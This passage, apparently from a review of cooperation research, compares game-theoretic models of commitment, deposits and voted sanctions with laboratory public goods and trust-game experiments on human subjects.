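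*Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* reports a similar result from an experiment with repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Strangers could make public statements before playing, and they cooperated less when they could publicly commit to an action. One possible reason is that one player's commitment doesn't bind the partner. In Han and colleagues' model, a proposer avoids this problem because the commitment takes effect only if the partner also accepts it.

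Another way to limit the risk is to commit a little at a time. Kurzban and colleagues put students in groups of five for ten rounds. Each student had 50 tokens a round, and every token contributed returned a third of a token to each member. During each 90-second round, players could see the others' contributions and adjust their own. In half of the groups, players could only raise their contributions, so each extra token was a small commitment. Contributions held fairly steady in these groups and fell in the others, although overall contributions did not differ significantly in statistical terms.

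Some players who could withdraw tokens faked commitment. They put large amounts into the group account, left them there for most of the round and took them out in the last few seconds.

In a second experiment, players saw only the highest or only the lowest contribution in their group. Small commitments worked best when players saw the lowest, because they knew that everyone had committed at least that much. Three of the five groups in this condition contributed between 60 and 100 per cent in the later rounds. Their members typically stayed one token above the minimum, which slowly raised it. The other two groups ended below 10 per cent. A single person who contributes nothing keeps the minimum at zero, and in one of these groups a player who gave nothing in seven of the ten rounds explained that this was the dominant strategy.

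These results are suggestive at best, because each condition had only five groups. They also depend on each round starting afresh. *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect* (Alt, Gallier and colleagues, 2022) tested a rule based on the Paris climate agreement, under which commitments can't decrease over time, and found that the rule did harm. People who can never lower a commitment have a reason to start with a small one.

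### Deposits when everyone must join

Gerber and Wichardt's deposit scheme protects people from committing alone, since everyone gets their deposit back if anyone refuses to pay one. Their proposal is theoretical, but *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) reports a laboratory test of a version of it.

With deposits, groups achieved nearly the full possible gain from cooperation when the agreement required everyone to join, but deposits were far less effective and sometimes disruptive when it required only some of them. A partial agreement gives people a reason to stay out and let others form it. The penalty for breaking the agreement can't explain the difference, because it applies only to people who have joined.

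The strict rule's success is impressive, since one refusal can easily block an agreement. Joining is an easy choice, though, because a member who joins loses nothing if another refuses.

A charge for joining would change that. *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (2007), an earlier version of Gerber and Wichardt's paper, lets the institution keep a small part of each deposit to pay for its work. The game then has two stable outcomes, one in which everybody pays and one in which nobody does. In the earlier five-player game, a player gains 2 if all five cooperate and loses the charge if anyone refuses. With a charge of 0.05, joining is worthwhile if the chance that the other four will all pay is more than 2.5 per cent. With a charge of 0.5, that chance must exceed 25 per cent, so each of the others must be at least 71 per cent likely to pay.

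Players also need enough money for both the contribution and the deposit. In the same game, contributing 1 requires total wealth of at least 1.4. Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing a large project into annual steps so members can reuse each refunded deposit for the next step.

Cherry and McEvoy (2017), in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, found that deposits remained highly effective when the benefits of cooperation were uncertain.

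### Groups that vote for their own fines

A vote can bind everyone, including people who would rather not have joined. In *Public goods and voting on formal sanction schemes* (Putterman, Tyran and Kamei, 2011), groups designed their own penalties by vote. The 80 subjects, all Brown University undergraduates, played 24 rounds in groups of five. Each player had 20 points a round, and every point contributed gave each group member 0.3 points, so the contributor lost a net 0.7.

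Eight groups never had fines. The other eight voted after every fourth round on whether to fine people for keeping points or for contributing them, how large the maximum fine should be, and how many points each person could keep or contribute before being fined. The instructions contained no hints about which choices might be sensible. To make full contribution the best choice for every member, a group had to fine its members more than 0.7 for each point they kept.

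Without fines, contributions began at about 40 per cent and declined. Seven of the eight voting groups had found an effective scheme by the third vote and kept one for the rest of the game. Putterman and colleagues recorded 420 contribution decisions in these seven groups during those last twelve rounds, and all but one were to give the full 20 points, the exception being a contribution of 19.

The eighth group chose fines that were too low, and its contributions fell. It then voted twice to fine people for contributing, which is antisocial punishment by majority decision. Such decisions were rare because 89 per cent of individual votes were for fining people who kept their points.

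These fines cost the groups nothing to set up, unlike pool punishment in the models, and set-up costs may matter a good deal. In *State or Nature*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014) let subjects choose between formal fines and punishing each other individually. They report that formal schemes the groups designed themselves were popular and efficient when they had no up-front cost.

Voting itself may also affect behaviour. In *Inherited Institutions* (2019), people cooperated more under a sanction their group had chosen by majority vote than under the same sanction when the experimenters imposed it. But the benefit disappeared in the next generation of subjects, who inherited the sanction without voting for it. The evolutionary models do not include this effect of voting because their players respond only to payoffs.

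### Will people fine those who don't pay for enforcement?

When a group has to pay for its own enforcement, some members will let others pay. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, asked whether people would agree to fine these second-order free-riders. In their experiment, 125 first-year biology students in Kiel played in groups of five. In each round, a student could stay out and receive €0.40, or join a public goods game in which contributions of €0.50 were multiplied by 3.1. Players could also pay a tax to fund an authority, which existed if at least one person paid. The more people paid, the less tax each of them owed.

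One kind of authority fined only those who didn't contribute. The other also fined those who didn't pay the tax. Each offence cost €1.

| | Fines for defectors only | Fines for tax evaders too |
|---|---|---|
| Share of players who cooperated | 61.4% | 96.5% |
| Average earnings per round | €0.63 | €0.86 |
| Predicted earnings with self-interested players | €0.73 | €0.90 |

After 20 rounds with both kinds of authority, the students chose between them for the last 15 rounds. Fifteen groups held a single secret vote that bound all their members, and 12 of them chose to fine tax evaders. In the other ten groups, each student picked an authority every round and played only with those who had picked the same one. At first, at least half the members chose to fine tax evaders in only two of these ten groups, although all ten had earned more that way. The share of students who chose to fine tax evaders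 rose from about 20 per cent in the first five rounds to 55 per cent in the last five. Over all 15 rounds, students in these ten groups earned an average of €0.64 a round, compared with €0.86 in the groups that voted.

Hilbe and colleagues suggest that a vote led people to think about the group and the long run. Judging by their questionnaires, many of those who could move seem to have hoped that everyone would play fair without an authority. None of the ten groups managed this for all 15 rounds.

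Moving first was also risky. At 20 per cent, only one student in a group of five chose the stricter authority on average, and a student who chose it alone had nobody to play with and received the €0.40. Two students who moved together, contributed and shared the tax would have earned €0.75 each. Students therefore faced a coordination problem as well as a motivation problem, much like a lone peer punisher in a population of defectors. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the vote, unlike moving, bound everyone and lasted for 15 rounds.

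This result bears on the model of Sasaki and colleagues, in which faithful committers fine people who contribute but refuse to join the agreement. Most of the Kiel groups voted to make themselves liable for similar fines, even though such fines might seem unfair to the people who pay them. In Kiel, however, an authority imposed the fines, so no student had to fine anyone personally or face revenge for it.

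### Which parts of the models have people tried?

The models cover many more arrangements than these experiments do.

| Mechanism in the models | Tested in these experiments? |
|---|---|
| Agreements without enforcement | Yes, most directly in a trust game where only one player could cheat |
| Deposits, with everyone or only some required to join | Yes |
| Fines on people who don't support enforcement | Yes, through an authority that players funded |
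| Reputation combined with peer punishment | Yes, in Rockenbach and Milinski's experiment, but without agreements |
| A proposer who pays to arrange an agreement and collects compensation | No |
| Prior commitment combined with peer punishment | No |
| Restricting what non-committers receive | No, since the ostracism experiments excluded people for what they had contributed |
| Reputation that depends only on keeping agreements | No |
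| A paid apology that keeps an agreement in force | No, only apologies outside such agreements |

The lack of an experiment combining commitment with peer punishment matters most for the claims of Han and Lenaerts and of Han. An experiment could give some groups paid agreements, some peer punishment, some both and some neither. Han's explanation would be easy to check in the groups with both. If it is right, people should make many agreements early on, when defection is common, and fewer later as cooperators who punish take over. If agreements stayed common and punishment stayed rare, his explanation would be wrong, even if the combination helped as he claims.

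Such an experiment should also let defectors punish. Han and Lenaerts's player that combines commitment with punishment loses its advantage over commitment free-riders when the free-riders can punish cooperators, so letting only cooperators punish would favour the combined player too much.

### How do the results compare with the predictions?

The arrangement cost has the least evidence, although much of the theory depends on it. In the two-player model, a proposer who pays the whole cost loses to commitment free-riders once that cost exceeds a third of the pair's gain from cooperating. Nobody in the trust game or in Putterman and colleagues' votes had to pay for an agreement, so those experiments can't show at what cost people would stop paying.

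The Kiel experiment comes closest. If all five students paid the tax, it cost each of them €0.15, and full cooperation gained each of them €1.05. Cooperation was still much lower when people could avoid the tax without being fined. This supports the models' prediction that sharing the cost matters, because an agreement can fail if members can leave the payment to others, even when the group would gain much more than it pays.

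The models predict a threshold beyond which heavier compensation has little further effect. Putterman and colleagues' data fit this fairly well. Whether a fine exceeded 0.7 per point predicted contributions at least as well as its exact size did. However, the groups chose their own fines, and those that chose effective ones may already have been more cooperative. The Kiel fines provide little evidence about a threshold, because the €1 fine was more than five times the €0.19 that a player saved by not contributing in a group of five.

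Promises fit the models less well. In the trust game, most people who promised to cooperate gave up $4 to keep their word, but a ready-made promise had almost no effect. The guilt penalty d can represent both results only if its size depends on how people make the promise.

Cherry and McEvoy's results are consistent with the models in which strict participation rules protect an agreement from people who refuse to join. They don't show whether everyone should always have to join. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts found that proposers could do better by tolerating one or two refusals when cooperation was very productive and agreements cost little. Testing this would require one experiment that varies both the multiplier and the number of members required.

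The models also don't capture the difference between voting and moving well. Their players change strategy individually, by imitating successful neighbours. The students who moved between authorities also acted individually, and their slow drift towards the stricter one looks much like social learning. A group that votes can skip that process, so evolutionary models may exaggerate how hard it is to establish enforcement among people who can meet and decide together.

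### What might change outside the laboratory?

Students in the trust game earned $16 on average for about an hour, and they gained only $4 by breaking a promise. Someone who keeps a promise when $4 is at stake might not keep it when a house or a career is. The Kiel students earned much more, about €69 each, but they made dozens of small decisions, and one bad round cost them little. They also had 20 practice rounds before choosing an authority, while countries negotiating a treaty rarely get to try out each version first.

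These students played the trust game, made gradual commitments or voted on fines at four universities, all in the United States or Germany. Herrmann and colleagues found large differences between cities in the same punishment game, so votes on fines could turn out differently elsewhere. In Putterman and colleagues' experiment, 11 per cent of votes were for fining contributors. If five people voted independently at that rate, a majority would support such fines about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent of the time at a rate of 40 per cent. Voting therefore protects cooperators well only where few people want to punish them. Even at Brown, the votes to fine contributors were concentrated enough for one group to adopt the policy twice.

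Enforcement is probably the biggest difference between the laboratory and the situations that deposits are supposed to help with. Subjects can take for granted that the experimenter sees every contribution, holds the money safely and has no reason to favour one player. Gerber and Wichardt argue that an institution holding deposits has an easier job than one collecting fines, because it only has to resist demands for repayment. This is plausible, but a powerful country might press hard for its money or dispute whether it had broken the agreement.

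McEvoy's *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system* separates two requirements for an effective penalty. It must be large enough to deter a country from breaking the agreement, and the country must believe that someone will impose it. Laboratory experiments with deposits can test the first requirement. To test the second, an experiment could give the deposits to another subject, who might make mistakes, accept bribes or keep the money.
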